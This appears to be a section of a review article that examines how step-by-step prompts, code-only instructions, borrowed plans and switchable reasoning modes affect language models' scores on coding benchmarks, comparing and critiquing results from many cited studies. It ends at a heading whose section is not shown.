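The base models' large gains don't seem to come from written reasoning. With the comment line, the 1.5B base model's answers shrank from 317 to 253 tokens on average. If the line had prompted the model to write out a chain of thought, its answers should have become longer.

The direct scores are also oddly low. The 14B base model solved 15.9 percent of HumanEval, less than the 7B, while its instruction-tuned version solved 84.1 percent. At 1.5B, the base model trailed the instruction-tuned one by 55 points on HumanEval but by only 6 on MBPP. This pattern suggests that something in the HumanEval prompt format lowered the base models' scores. Nearly half of the small base model's direct answers hit the cap. The comment may have helped mainly by making the text look like the start of an ordinary, documented program.

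Ghoshal and colleagues also tried ten other comment lines, which makes it possible to check this. They report those results for half of the problems, 82 in the case of HumanEval:

| Comment line | Qwen 1.5B base | Qwen 1.5B instruct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.9% | 47.6% |
| "Think step by step before implementing" | 15.9% | 34.1% |
| "Plan your solution before coding" | 11.0% | 48.8% |
| "Write code that passes all test cases" | 14.6% | 47.6% |
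| "As an expert Python programmer" | 8.5% | 56.1% |
| "Use type hints throughout" | 22.0% | 53.7% |

Asking the base model for type hints (labels stating what kind of value each variable holds) had a larger effect than asking it to think. Asking the instruction-tuned model for a plan did not lower its score, but asking it to think step by step lowered the score by 13 points. Both instructions ask for reasoning before code, so the drop is due as much to the particular wording as to reasoning in general.

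If an evaluator could pick the best of the 12 prompts (the direct one and 11 comment lines) for each problem, the instruction-tuned model would reach 78.0 percent on this half. This amounts to allowing 12 attempts, so the figure is of little use for judging any one prompt, but it does show that the model solves different problems with different prompts. When the study used a small network trained to choose a prompt from the model's internal activations, the score was 53.7 percent, slightly below that of the best fixed line. In a related test, the comment line's presence could be detected from activations in the first few layers, both in models that it helps and in models that it hurts. This is unsurprising, since the input text differs, and it doesn't explain why the line helps some models and hurts others.

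Worked examples are another way to separate the effect of format from the effect of reasoning. *Intention Chain-of-Thought Prompting with Dynamic Routing for Code Generation* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compares direct prompting with a step-by-step request and with a prompt that shows three problems and their code but no reasoning. None of the three models tested has a reasoning stage. Each score averages 20 sampled programs per problem, and the MBPP figures are for a cleaned set of 427 tasks.

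| Model | Benchmark | Direct | Three examples, code only | Step-by-step request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | HumanEval | 75.5% | 72.8% | 75.7% |
| | MBPP | 61.4% | 68.7% | 66.7% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | HumanEval | 46.0% | 72.7% | 63.7% |
| | MBPP | 46.1% | 73.4% | 38.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | HumanEval | 85.6% | 84.8% | 90.9% |
| | MBPP | 89.0% | 89.2% | 84.9% |

DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B seems to have done poorly on HumanEval with the direct prompt for some reason unrelated to planning. Prompting it to reason raised its score by 18 points, but giving it examples that contain no reasoning raised it by 27. Its direct score is also well below the 67.7 percent that the much smaller 1.3B version reached in the study by Ghoshal and colleagues. The direct and example-based prompts had the same tight output cap of 300 tokens, and the examples may have helped by showing the model how to answer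 briefly.

DeepSeek-V3's 5-point gain on HumanEval is more convincing, because the examples gave it no such benefit. But the same request lowered its MBPP score by 4 points. On McEval, a set of 50 Python problems, its score rose from 33.2 to 54.0 percent, but the examples alone brought it to 51.6. Only the remaining 2.4 points could be due to reasoning, and that difference is too small to support a conclusion with only 50 problems.

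### Larger models and borrowed plans

Jin and colleagues covered stronger models with five prompting methods. "Direct" gives only the task, and the second method adds "Let's think step by step". For the other three, a different model writes the reasoning and the tested model turns it into code. GPT-5-Mini wrote two kinds of plan, one that splits the task into subtasks and one that fits a fixed template, and DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, wrote long free-form reasoning. The HumanEval scores were:

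| Model | Direct | "Step by step" | Subtask plan (GPT-5-Mini) | Template plan (GPT-5-Mini) | Reasoning (DeepSeek-R1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 78.1% | 78.7% | 82.3% | 86.0% | 86.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 89.6% | 88.4% | 92.7% | 90.9% | 93.9% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 92.1% | 86.0% | 94.5% | 95.7% | 96.3% |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B | 93.9% | 86.0% | 97.0% | 96.3% | 93.9% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 68.3% | 68.3% | 89.0% | 90.2% | 95.7% |
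| GPT-5 | 95.7% | 96.3% | 96.3% | 94.5% | 95.7% |

GPT-3.5-Turbo gained nothing when asked to think, but it matched GPT-5's direct score when given DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. That gain mostly reflects DeepSeek-R1's ability to solve the problem. It doesn't measure how much GPT-3.5-Turbo loses when a prompt stops it from planning, because GPT-3.5-Turbo could not have written that plan. Only the first two columns compare a model with itself. GPT-5's row can't show how these prompts affect a model without a reasoning stage, because GPT-5 has one and the paper doesn't give its setting.

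Among the five models without a reasoning stage, asking for step-by-step thinking had almost no effect on three and lowered the scores of the two Qwen3 models by 6 and 8 points. Jin and colleagues ran five more Python benchmarks, and the averages over all six show a similar pattern. The paper's row of averages swaps the direct and step-by-step figures for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and GPT-3.5-Turbo, which makes their small gains look like small losses. Recomputed from the individual scores, the average changes are +1.1 points for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, +0.7 for GPT-3.5-Turbo, −1.7 for Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, −4.6 for Qwen3-Coder-30B and −5.8 for Qwen3-Coder-480B, which is still a decline overall.

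At least half of each Qwen3 loss comes from BigCodeBench, which tests the use of many software libraries. Both models scored 31.76 percent on it with the direct prompt and 14.19 percent with the phrase. These scores are multiples of 1/148, which fits the benchmark's hard subset of 148 tasks and not the roughly 1,140 that the paper describes, so each model solved 26 fewer tasks with the phrase. Jin and colleagues attribute the Qwen3 losses to poor spontaneous reasoning in models that use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, but they did not test this. The identical drop in a 30B and a 480B model could equally come from errors in extracting the code or from truncated outputs, and the paper does not report an output cap.

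The phrase produced its largest gain on MHPP, a set of 210 harder problems, where it raised Qwen2.5-Coder-7B's score from 8.6 to 21.9 percent. It lowered Qwen3-Coder-30B's score on the same benchmark by 6 points, so difficulty alone doesn't predict whether the phrase helps.

Results from other programming languages make the overall decline look less general. On HumanEval-XL, which translates HumanEval-style problems into 12 languages, the paper's model averages work out to 71.4 percent with direct prompting and 71.9 percent with the phrase. Scores in individual languages changed much more. With the phrase, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B lost 17.5 points in PHP and gained 11 in C#. The percentages suggest that each language has only about 80 problems, so some of these changes are probably due to chance.

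Jin and colleagues also replaced GPT-5-Mini's template plans with plans from a fine-tuned 7B model that followed the same template. With the 7B model's plans, scores averaged about 3 points below direct prompting, whereas GPT-5-Mini's plans had raised them by about 5. This fits the mixed results for models that write their own plans, since letting a model reason helps only if it reasons well enough about that kind of problem.

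*Qiskit QuantumKatas* (2026), which tests models on quantum programming, reports a similar split. Three of its 16 models did best with a chain-of-thought prompt. That prompt mostly helped models trained to reason and tended to lower the scores of the rest.

### Earlier results

Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2024) had already reported small average effects in *The Impact of Prompt Programming on Function-Level Code Generation*. They built CodePromptEval from 221 Python functions in real software projects and used it to test GPT-4o, Llama3-70B and Mistral-Small. Each prompt included or omitted five elements: input-output examples, a request to reason, a persona, a list of available packages, and the function's signature (its name and parameters). This gives 32 prompts per function and 7,072 in all.

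The request to reason read "Think carefully and logically, explaining your answer step by step." Every prompt, including this one, began with "Respond with a Python function in one code block." That sentence doesn't forbid prose, but a model could take it to mean it should reply with only a code block. The study may therefore underestimate the effect reasoning can have when the prompt clearly allows it.

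The journal version (2025) ran every prompt three times. For GPT-4o, the prompt that added only the request to reason scored lowest of all 32, at 47.1 percent, while the best prompt, which combined examples with the signature, reached 57.5 percent. But a regression over all the combinations found no significant main effect of the request in any of the three models, so the last-place score is weaker evidence against the request than it appears.

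The kind of task helps explain why reasoning mattered so little. GPT-4o's functions crashed more often than they returned wrong results. Models often got the number or order of arguments wrong because the prompt left out the function signature, which planning cannot recover. All three models passed nearly 90 percent of the functions that needed only Python's standard library, but just 31 to 41 percent of those that depended on other code in the same class.

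Reasoning helped on a task that required several steps but supplied the needed information in the prompt. In *HumanEval Pro and MBPP Pro* (2024), the model solves a simple problem and then uses that solution to solve a harder one. A chain-of-thought prompt raised the scores of GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V2.5 and two Qwen2.5-Coder models on HumanEval Pro but brought no clear gain on MBPP Pro. With that prompt, the number of GPT-4o's programs that ran but failed a test fell from 28 to 24.

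### When the prompt does forbid an explanation

In nearly all of these experiments, as in the earlier tests of comment policies, the model could still explain its answer in the direct condition. In *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026) examined how much this matters in mathematics and logic. They found that 16 of 20 published comparisons did nothing to constrain the direct answer.

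They then measured the gain from chain of thought against two baselines. In the "requested" baseline, the prompt asked for the final answer without working. The "forced" baseline added a forced start and stopped the model after 16 more tokens. Qwen4-Max, a commercial model that they ran with its reasoning mode off, gained 2.7 points on competition mathematics against the requested baseline and 16.0 against the forced one. It had given long answers to 79 percent of the questions despite the instruction. Those long answers account for most of the difference. If w is the share of long answers, then roughly

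$$\text{gain over requested} \approx (1 - w)\times \text{gain over forced}$$

and (1 − 0.79) × 16.0 gives 3.4 points, close to the 2.7 that they measured.

Stronger wording only partly solved the problem. When 29 open-weight models were told not to show any working "under any circumstances", they still answered school mathematics questions at length a third of the time. In about one in five pairs of models, switching between the two baselines also changed which model gained more.

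The formula doesn't work for code, because any program is longer than 16 tokens, so length doesn't separate reasoning from the answer. With code, too, a model may reason without being asked to. In the study by Ghoshal and colleagues, the instruction-tuned Qwen model wrote 227 tokens per answer with the direct prompt, compared with 169 for the instruction-tuned DeepSeek model, and some of the extra length may be explanation. When GPT-3.5-Turbo scores exactly the same with and without "Let's think step by step", reasoning may not help it, or it may have reasoned both times.

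*Where Do Large Language Models Fail on Competitive Programming?* (Jha and Jha, 2026) tested an explicit ban, using GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 315 problems from the contest site Codeforces. One system prompt was "Output ONLY the complete Python code inside a markdown block. No explanations." The other replaced the ban with "First, write a detailed algorithmic plan and mathematical proof of your approach." Claude Sonnet 4.6 can run with a reasoning stage. The paper's description of the set-up does not include this setting, but an output cap of 2,048 tokens suggests that it was off.

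| | GPT-4o, code only | GPT-4o, plan and proof | Claude, code only | Claude, plan and proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problems solved | 145 (46.0%) | 116 (36.8%) | 196 (62.2%) | 200 (63.5%) |
| Programs with invalid syntax | – | 6 | 9 | 31 |

GPT-4o scored 9 points higher when the prompt banned explanation. Invalid syntax explains at most 6 of the 29 problems it lost under the other prompt. Most of its failures were programs that ran but gave wrong answers.

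Claude's scores were nearly equal under the two prompts because two changes offset each other. With the code-only prompt, 306 of its programs had valid syntax, and 64 percent of those passed. With the plan and proof, only 284 had valid syntax, but 70 percent of those passed. Jha and Jha attribute the syntax errors to careless formatting in long answers. Truncation is another likely cause, since a long proof can use up the 2,048 tokens before the program ends, and an incomplete program is usually invalid Python. Planning may therefore have improved Claude's programs by several points, but losing 22 others to syntax errors offset most of the gain. The comparison is rough because the programs that failed to parse may have been for harder problems.

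Two features of the study limit what it can show about bans on step-by-step reasoning. It ran each program on at most three public tests, so some wrong programs will have passed. The problems are also older than both models' training data, so the models may have recalled some solutions, in which case a plan would add little.

A code-only prompt also restricts the output format, which can affect scores by itself. *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026) tested five OpenAI models on short Python problems, using prompts that combined strict output formats with personas and urgent wording. The combination made some models less reliable, but the two GPT-4.1 models resisted it. Prompts with more constraints were also longer, so the study can't fully separate the effect of the constraints from that of length.

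The two most direct tests of how a ban affects coding scores used different comparison prompts, which may explain why their results seem to disagree. Pan and colleagues banned comments and explanatory text, and some models scored lower than they did with a prompt that left them free to explain. Jha and Jha found that GPT-4o scored higher when it had to write code immediately than when it had to write a plan and proof first. Finding out whether the ban also beats giving GPT-4o neither instruction would take a third run of the same 315 problems.

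## What do comparisons with reasoning switched on show?

When a model has a reasoning setting, an evaluator can run the same weights on the same problems with the reasoning stage on and off. This is a cleaner test than changing the prompt because it doesn't depend on how the model interprets an instruction. But it tests only the effect of that stage, and a model may still reason in its visible answer when the stage is off.

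Huang, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Does More Thinking Pay Off?*, compared Qwen3-32B with and without reasoning on 866 Python tasks and repeated the comparison five times. Reasoning raised the average score on all three benchmarks by 1.4 to 5.4 percentage points and used a median of more than 2,000 tokens per task.

### Code generation and bug fixing

Two of the benchmarks, HumanEval Pro and MBPP Pro, are the paired-problem sets described earlier. The third, BugsInPy, contains real bugs from 17 open-source Python projects. The model receives the buggy code, the test command and, where available, the failing test. It must return a corrected function, which the harness inserts into the project before running the tests. Huang and colleagues first removed tasks that would not give a fair result, including 68 bugs whose official fix failed the tests and 83 whose tests timed out, leaving 328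 of the original 501.

All runs used a 4-bit compressed version of the model, a context limit of 32,768 tokens and a temperature of 0.6, which makes replies vary from run to run. If the reasoning never finished, the answer counted as empty.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Reasoning off | Reasoning on | Runs with a significant difference | Median reasoning tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval Pro | 164 | 71.1% | 76.5% | 2 of 5 | 3,318 |
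| MBPP Pro | 374 | 68.1% | 69.5% | 0 of 5 | 2,221 |
| BugsInPy | 328 | 3.5% | 7.9% | 4 of 5 | 3,469 |

With reasoning on, the model solved about 9 more problems on HumanEval Pro, 5 more on MBPP Pro and 14 more on BugsInPy. The HumanEval Pro gain is probably real, since the model scored higher with reasoning in all five runs and the 95 percent confidence interval is 2.3 to 8.5 points. However, in three of those runs, taken alone, the difference would not have been significant. For MBPP Pro the interval is −0.8 to 3.6 points, so the gain could be zero.

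Reasoning used roughly 61,000 tokens for each additional task solved on HumanEval Pro, 79,000 on BugsInPy and 159,000 on MBPP Pro. These estimates divide the median number of reasoning tokens by the gain. They are probably too low, because a few very long traces would pull the mean above the median.

HumanEval Pro and MBPP Pro start from similar scores, so room for improvement doesn't fully explain the difference in their gains. The paper that introduced the two benchmarks reported the same split with visible reasoning. The tasks themselves therefore seem to matter more than where the model reasons. One possible reason is that MBPP's very short task descriptions omit details that the tests check and that planning cannot recover.

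For code generation, Huang and colleagues asked for both functions in one code block but did not ban an explanation around it. For bug fixing, they asked for only the complete fixed function. With reasoning off, the model could therefore still plan in its answer on the two code-generation benchmarks, while the BugsInPy setup was close to the bare-code condition. This may partly explain why reasoning more than doubled the bug-fixing score.

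Bug fixing also calls for a different kind of reasoning. Huang and colleagues labelled 3,943 segments from 104 reasoning traces by four models. In code generation, 43 percent of segments chose an approach and 34 percent checked one. In bug fixing, 46 percent diagnosed the fault, 37 percent planned the repair and only 5 percent checked it. A model that has to start writing the corrected function at once has to skip the diagnosis or do it without writing anything down. (The two main annotators initially agreed on only 69 percent of segments, so these shares are approximate.)

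Models that reasoned at greater length did not score higher. On HumanEval Pro, Qwen3-32B and three other reasoning models scored between 76.0 and 77.1 percent, although Qwen3-32B used roughly 800 to 900 more tokens per task than the others. On MBPP Pro, QwQ-32B and the 70-billion-parameter R1-Distill-Llama scored 67.5 and 65.7 percent with reasoning, slightly below Qwen3-32B without it. These models differ in much more than how long they reason, so only the comparison of Qwen3-32B with and without reasoning isolates its effect.

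### How much of the trace does the program need?

On a HumanEval Pro problem that asks for the two closest numbers in a list, Qwen3-32B wrote 7,430 tokens of reasoning before giving a correct solution of 12 lines and 103 tokens. The reasoning included the complete function, then continued for another 211 tokens.

To test how much of such a trace is necessary, Huang and colleagues stored one trace per task, cut it at a fixed point and added what remained to the prompt. Qwen3-32B then wrote the program with its reasoning stage off. The table shows the results for Qwen3's own traces, and the last row gives the scores from the main experiment for comparison.

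| Share of the trace kept | HumanEval Pro | MBPP Pro |
|---|---|---|
| All | 76.8% | 70.1% |
| First 75% | 76.2% | 69.3% |
| First 50% | 74.2% | 69.5% |
| First 25% | 72.0% | 67.9% |
| None | 71.1% | 68.1% |

When the prompt included the full reasoning trace, the model did as well with reasoning off as it had with reasoning on. The benefit therefore comes from the reasoning text, and the setting matters because it makes the model write that text.

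Huang and colleagues conclude that half of a trace can be removed without a significant loss of accuracy. But the full trace adds less than 6 points on HumanEval Pro, and the first half preserves only about 3 of them. The loss of 2.6 points is about four problems, which is hard to detect with a test corrected for 180 comparisons. Results varied for other models' traces. With half of each trace, QwQ-32B's score on HumanEval Pro fell from 79.3 to 76.2 percent, while R1-Distill-Qwen-32B's rose from 78.7 to 79.1 percent.

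Stopping soon after the first complete function appeared was no more reliable. It lowered the HumanEval Pro score for Qwen3's traces by 3 points, which suggests that checking a draft helped there, but it raised the MBPP Pro score for QwQ-32B's traces by 1.3 points.

### Shorter reasoning on standard and hard tasks

In *An Empirical Study of Reasoning Steps in Thinking Code LLMs*, Xue, Uddin and Wang (2025) asked models to shorten or lengthen their reasoning. They gave 100 BigCodeBench tasks to six reasoning models: DeepSeek-R1, o3-mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, Gemini 2.5 Flash and QwQ. Fourteen tasks came from the benchmark's hard subset and 86 from the rest, which the study calls "Full". The models solved 29 to 56 percent of the Full tasks and 14 to 36 percent of the hard ones.

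For each task that a model had solved, Xue and colleagues reduced the number of reasoning steps until the program failed. On standard tasks, models often still succeeded after cuts of 10 to 30 percent. Gemini 2.5 Flash tolerated the cuts best, while o3-mini mostly withstood cuts of only 10 to 20 percent. On hard tasks, most models failed after a 10 percent cut.

In one case, a model had to shorten its plan from seven steps to four. The new plan left out reading the input file, writing the output file and returning its path, and so did the program. This is the steering effect described earlier.

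Adding steps to failed attempts helped less predictably. Lengthening the reasoning by 50 to 80 percent let some models solve some of the tasks they had failed, but results did not improve steadily as the reasoning grew. In one successful case, going from six steps to nine led the model to handle a missing file, an empty table and non-numeric columns, all of which its first program had got wrong.

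The contrast between standard and hard tasks rests on only two to five solved hard tasks per model, so a curve that drops sharply after a small cut may reflect just two failures. Some of the decline may also be ordinary variation between runs. The curves start at 100 percent by definition, but a model that passed a task once may fail it on a second attempt even with no cut. The same problem affects the test of longer reasoning, since the models would have passed some of the failed tasks on a second attempt without it.

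It is also unclear how closely these steps reflect the reasoning stage. To make the models comparable, Xue and colleagues told all of them to write their reasoning in numbered steps, including DeepSeek-R1, which already returns its reasoning separately. The study may therefore have changed a plan that each model wrote on request, while hidden reasoning such as o3-mini's continued. This makes the result at least as relevant to prompts that restrict visible planning as to reasoning budgets.

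Other work also finds larger benefits on harder or less familiar tasks. *LiveFMBench* (2026) tests whether models can write formal specifications, which state precisely what a program must do. Thinking mode raised every model's score, by between 19 and 2,466 percent in relative terms, and the gains tended to be larger on newer problems. A 2,466 percent gain is possible only if the score without thinking was below 4 percent, so the relative figures exaggerate some of the differences. *AdaptThink* (2025), which trains models to decide when to reason, found that reasoning had notable benefits only on challenging problems. Skipping it on simpler ones could reduce computation and improve accuracy.

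HumanEval Pro and MBPP Pro consist of short functions, and Qwen3-32B solved about 70 percent of them with reasoning switched off. The few points it gained with reasoning switched on are therefore a poor guide to how much reasoning helps on difficult contest problems.

### Can a prompt switch off the reasoning stage?

Researchers usually turn the reasoning stage off by changing the text around the model's reply. In *Reasoning Models Can Be Effective Without Thinking*, Ma, He and colleagues (2025) used the forced start described earlier, filling the reasoning block with one sentence saying that the thinking was finished. AdaptThink uses a simpler method, making the end-of-reasoning marker the first token of the reply so that the block is empty. The model then writes its visible answer because that is what followed the marker in its training.

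In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) turned reasoning off in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B with a template that closed the reasoning block before the model began. They also prevented the model from generating the token that opens a new block, since a model could in principle start reasoning again without that restriction.

An instruction not to reason only adds a sentence to the input, so the model can still use its reasoning stage. QwQ-32B and the R1-Distill models have no official switch for turning that stage off. Huang and colleagues decided not to substitute an instruction, because telling a model to suppress its reasoning would create a different condition from turning the stage off.

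An evaluator would have to count reasoning tokens with and without a no-reasoning instruction to find out how well it works. Huang and colleagues, Ma and colleagues, and Liu and Han all used mechanical methods, so their results don't show this. The survey mentioned earlier reports that reasoning models often reason even when told to skip to the answer, but this doesn't show how much shorter their reasoning becomes. Unless token counts confirm that a model skipped its reasoning, its score under a no-reasoning instruction can't be treated as a score with reasoning switched off.

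Models may reason very little even with a reasoning setting turned on. *Compared to What?* (2026) measured security flaws in infrastructure code, the files that configure servers and networks. With extended thinking on, models used a median of only 29 reasoning tokens on simple tasks and 151 on complex ones, although the configured budget allowed far more. On simple tasks, their code still had 13 percent fewer flaws for its length than with standard generation, while a request to think step by step made no significant difference. So few reasoning tokens seem unlikely to account for the whole improvement, so something else that changes with the setting may have contributed.

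### Thinking aloud in the answer

The opposite problem arises when the reasoning stage is off but the model keeps reasoning in its visible answer. Lei and colleagues found this on mathematics questions, and there is now some evidence of it in code generation. When Ma and colleagues skipped the reasoning stage of R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, its output became two to five times shorter on most benchmarks but not much shorter on LiveCodeBench. The model seems to have moved much of its reasoning into the answer there.

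*Breaking the Space Barrier and its Application to Language Model Inference* (2026), a paper mainly about faster text generation, shows the same behaviour in a small model. On 40 easy and medium LiveCodeBench problems, with thinking off and the official prompt, which permits explanation, Qwen3.5-4B reasoned in prose before writing its code. With output capped at 1,024 tokens, 23 of the 40 answers reached the cap and the model solved only 8 problems. With a cap of 4,096 tokens, about half of the answers were still cut off.

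Turning reasoning on made truncation worse. In a separate run on 20 problems with reasoning on, only 5 answers finished within the cap, and all 5 were correct. The resulting Pass@1 of 25 percent, reported alone, would reflect the cap more than the model's ability.

Training probably explains some of this. According to *ChatGPT Grovels, Qwen3 Takes on DeepSeek-R1, Johnson & Johnson Reveals AI Strategy*, a newsletter from the education company DeepLearning.AI, Alibaba first trained the Qwen3 models on long chains of thought, including ones about coding, and rewarded successful solutions. It then used these partly trained models to generate data for the non-reasoning mode. A non-reasoning mode trained on a reasoning model's answers could easily learn to write out its reasoning too.

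The behaviour isn't limited to Qwen. Gwern's *'inner monologue (AI)' directory* lists a 2025 post by Maini on why non-thinking models have started "thinking out loud", and describes it as tracking the rise of such reasoning data in OpenAI's models between June 2023 and August 2025. Newer models without a reasoning stage may therefore lose more under a code-only prompt than older ones that rarely wrote explanations, just as the models that commented most heavily lost more when Pan and colleagues banned comments.

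The measured gain from switching reasoning on also depends on whether the prompt lets the model explain itself in its answer. The gain will usually be larger when a code-only prompt applies in both conditions, because the model then has almost nowhere to reason outside the reasoning stage, whereas a model that can explain itself may already be reasoning in its answer. Two studies could therefore report different gains for the same model on the same benchmark solely because one used a code-only prompt and the other didn't.

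### Coding agents and effort levels

A coding agent can reason at more points because it reads files and runs commands over many steps before it submits a change. Liu and Han tested how much the reasoning stage matters in this setting. They used the 45 hardest tasks they could run from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real problems from open-source Python projects. Annotators had estimated that each task would take a person at least an hour.

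Qwen3.6-35B-A3B attempted the tasks in three agent programs, twice with thinking on and twice with it off. HY4-Preview attempted them once in each mode.

| Model and agent program | Thinking off | Thinking on | Median output tokens, off | Median output tokens, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6, Claude Code | 25.6% | 23.3% | 24,550 | 27,761 |
| Qwen3.6, OpenCode | 18.2% | 14.8% | 15,950 | 14,018 |
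| Qwen3.6, mini-SWE-agent | 20.0% | 31.1% | 20,582 | 25,198 |
| HY4-Preview, Claude Code | 40.0% | 51.1% | 15,001 | 43,189 |

For Qwen3.6, thinking helped only in mini-SWE-agent, the simplest of the three programs, where it raised the score by 11 points. In the other two, the model did slightly better without thinking, but the differences were too small to mean much. Even the 11-point difference is weak evidence, because it was one of four comparisons and its p-value was 0.04. HY4-Preview also gained 11 points, but this came from a single run in each mode and was not significant.

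The token counts may explain why the effect was so uneven. With thinking off, Qwen3.6 produced almost as many tokens in Claude Code as with thinking on, and more in OpenCode. It also took more steps in both programs, so running extra commands may have partly replaced thinking in advance. HY4-Preview's output, by contrast, fell by about two thirds.

A stronger model lost little when it didn't reason. Claude Opus 5 solved 35 or 36 of the 45 tasks with a recent release of Claude Code, and 34 with a year-old release that did not turn thinking on by default. With the old release, it used no reasoning tokens and cost less than half as much per task. But the releases also differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning.

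Effort levels allow a finer comparison than switching reasoning on or off. In November 2025, Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about new models, reported OpenAI's figures for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max on SWE-bench Verified. The model scored 76.5 percent at "high" effort and 77.9 percent at "xhigh", a difference of about seven tasks out of 500. Liu and Han cite earlier work in which scores on this benchmark varied by 2.2 to 6 points across ten runs of an unchanged set-up. The 1.4-point gain could therefore easily be chance, at least if each figure comes from a single run.

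*Toward Functional and Non-Functional Evaluation of Application-Level Code Generation* (2026) had models write whole applications in one attempt and found that higher cost did not bring consistent gains in correctness. Thinking models cost more on average, and the price of a full benchmark run ranged from $0.15 for DeepSeek-V3.2 to $16.63 for the thinking version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Most of these comparisons are between different models, however, so they provide little evidence of how reasoning affects a given model.

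### Comparisons at equal budgets

Reasoning usually uses more tokens, so its advantage might come only from the higher token count. The same number of tokens might help more in another form, such as a longer visible answer or several short attempts.

Ma and colleagues compared R1-Distill-Qwen-32B with and without its reasoning stage on mathematics, formal proofs and LiveCodeBench. They first let responses run to their natural length in both conditions. Skipping the reasoning stage made no difference on the proofs but lowered accuracy on the other benchmarks, at least for single attempts. They then gave both conditions similar token budgets on those other benchmarks. When the model reached the limit, the harness closed any unfinished reasoning block and made the model give its final answer immediately.

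On AMC 2023, a set of American competition problems, the model scored 51.3 percent without the reasoning stage and 28.9 percent with it when both had about 700 tokens. A budget that small probably cuts off most of the reasoning before it reaches a conclusion, so the result reflects truncation as much as reasoning. With around 3,500 tokens, the model did better with the stage on, again for single attempts.

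LiveCodeBench was the exception, because the model got a higher Pass@1 there with the reasoning stage on, even at low token budgets. Skipping the stage hardly shortened the output, so the comparison was largely between reasoning in the stage and reasoning in the answer, with similar numbers of tokens. This is evidence against the idea that the reasoning stage helps on code only by using more tokens. However, it comes from one model, whose training always put a reasoning stage before the answer. An empty reasoning block may have differed from what the model was trained on, so a model with a trained non-reasoning mode might lose less accuracy when the stage is skipped.

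Several short attempts are another way to spend the tokens. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k programs passes all the tests. If a model writes n programs for a problem and c of them are correct, the estimate for that problem is

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

If 4 of 16 programs are correct, pass@1 is 25 percent but pass@4 is 73 percent. Ma and colleagues found that when the number of tokens was held equal, the model did better without its reasoning stage on every benchmark at the largest number of attempts they tested, which was 16 for LiveCodeBench.

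This advantage is only useful to someone who can tell which program is correct. In mathematics, a vote among the model's final answers can select one, but two correct programs rarely have the same text. Ma and colleagues therefore picked the program in which the model was most confident, and skipping the reasoning stage was less effective on LiveCodeBench than on the mathematics benchmarks. A programmer with a good set of tests could run all 16 programs and keep one that passes, but a benchmark that reports Pass@1 gives the model a single attempt.

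## What did EsoLang-Bench measure with its code-only prompt?

OpenAI's GPT-5.4 solved 2 of 80 problems in Brainfuck, a deliberately awkward programming language, when it had to answer with only code. In a study published a month later, it solved 79 of the 80 as a coding agent that could run programs. The problems come from *EsoLang-Bench*, which Aman Sharma and Paras Chopra of the research lab Lossfunk published in March 2026 and revised in May. The code-only prompt may not explain the low score, because many other things changed between the two tests and the prompt still let GPT-5.4 use its reasoning stage.

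### Simple problems in awkward languages

People design esoteric languages as puzzles or jokes, not for practical work. Brainfuck has eight one-character commands, which move along a row of memory cells, change the number in a cell, read or print one character, and control loops. In Befunge-98, execution travels across a two-dimensional grid of characters. A Whitespace program consists of spaces, tabs and line breaks. Shakespeare programs read like plays, and Unlambda has functions but no variables.

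The problems range from printing "Hello World" to finding the last person left in a circle when every k-th person drops out. There are four difficulty tiers of 20 problems each. Each problem has six tests, and a program must produce exactly the right output on all six.

Most of the difficulty lies in the translation. Adding two integers takes one line of Python, but Brainfuck reads one character at a time and each cell holds only a number from 0 to 255. This program looks like an addition:

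```
,>,[<+>-]<.
```

The program reads two characters, adds their codes and prints the character with the resulting code. For the input "5 7", it adds 53 (the code for "5") and 32 (the code for the space) and prints "U". A correct program has to recognise minus signs, store numbers digit by digit, carry, and turn the result back into characters.

The system prompt tells the model to "output ONLY valid code in this esoteric language" and bans explanations, comments and markdown. It also contains a guide to the language, about 80 to 140 lines long. The strict format has a practical purpose in Brainfuck, where full stops, commas and hyphens are all commands. An English explanation beside the program would change what the program does unless the harness removed it.

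Sharma and Chopra tested five models with five strategies. Besides asking for a single reply, they tried adding three solved examples, feeding test results back for up to five rounds, adding advice from a critic model, and adding a planner that first wrote the algorithm in pseudocode. Each reply could have up to 32,000 tokens. GPT-5.4, at its highest reasoning effort, scored as follows:

| Language | Single reply | Three examples | Test results fed back | Critic's advice | Separate planner |
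|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brainfuck | 2.5% | 2.5% | 6.2% | 3.8% | 5.0% |
| Befunge-98 | 2.5% | 8.8% | 11.2% | 10.0% | 8.8% |
| Whitespace | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Unlambda | 0% | 0% | 1.2% | 0% | 0% |
| Shakespeare | 2.5% | 1.2% | 2.5% | 2.5% | 1.2% |

The best result for any model in any language was 11.2 percent, or 9 problems. One problem is worth 1.25 percentage points, so many of the differences in the table are only one or two problems. No model solved any problem above the easiest tier. Eight attempts per problem hardly helped, raising GPT-5.4's score from 2.5 to 3.8 percent on Brainfuck and from 5.0 to 8.8 percent on Befunge-98.

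In Python and JavaScript, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved all 80 problems through the same pipeline, and Qwen3-235B and Kimi K2.5 each missed one. The models therefore knew the algorithms, and the pipeline could score correct programs. The code-only prompt could still have lowered scores in the esoteric languages, because a model may be able to write a Python solution from memory but need to work through many steps before writing the same solution in Brainfuck.

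### Did the ban on explanations cause the failures?

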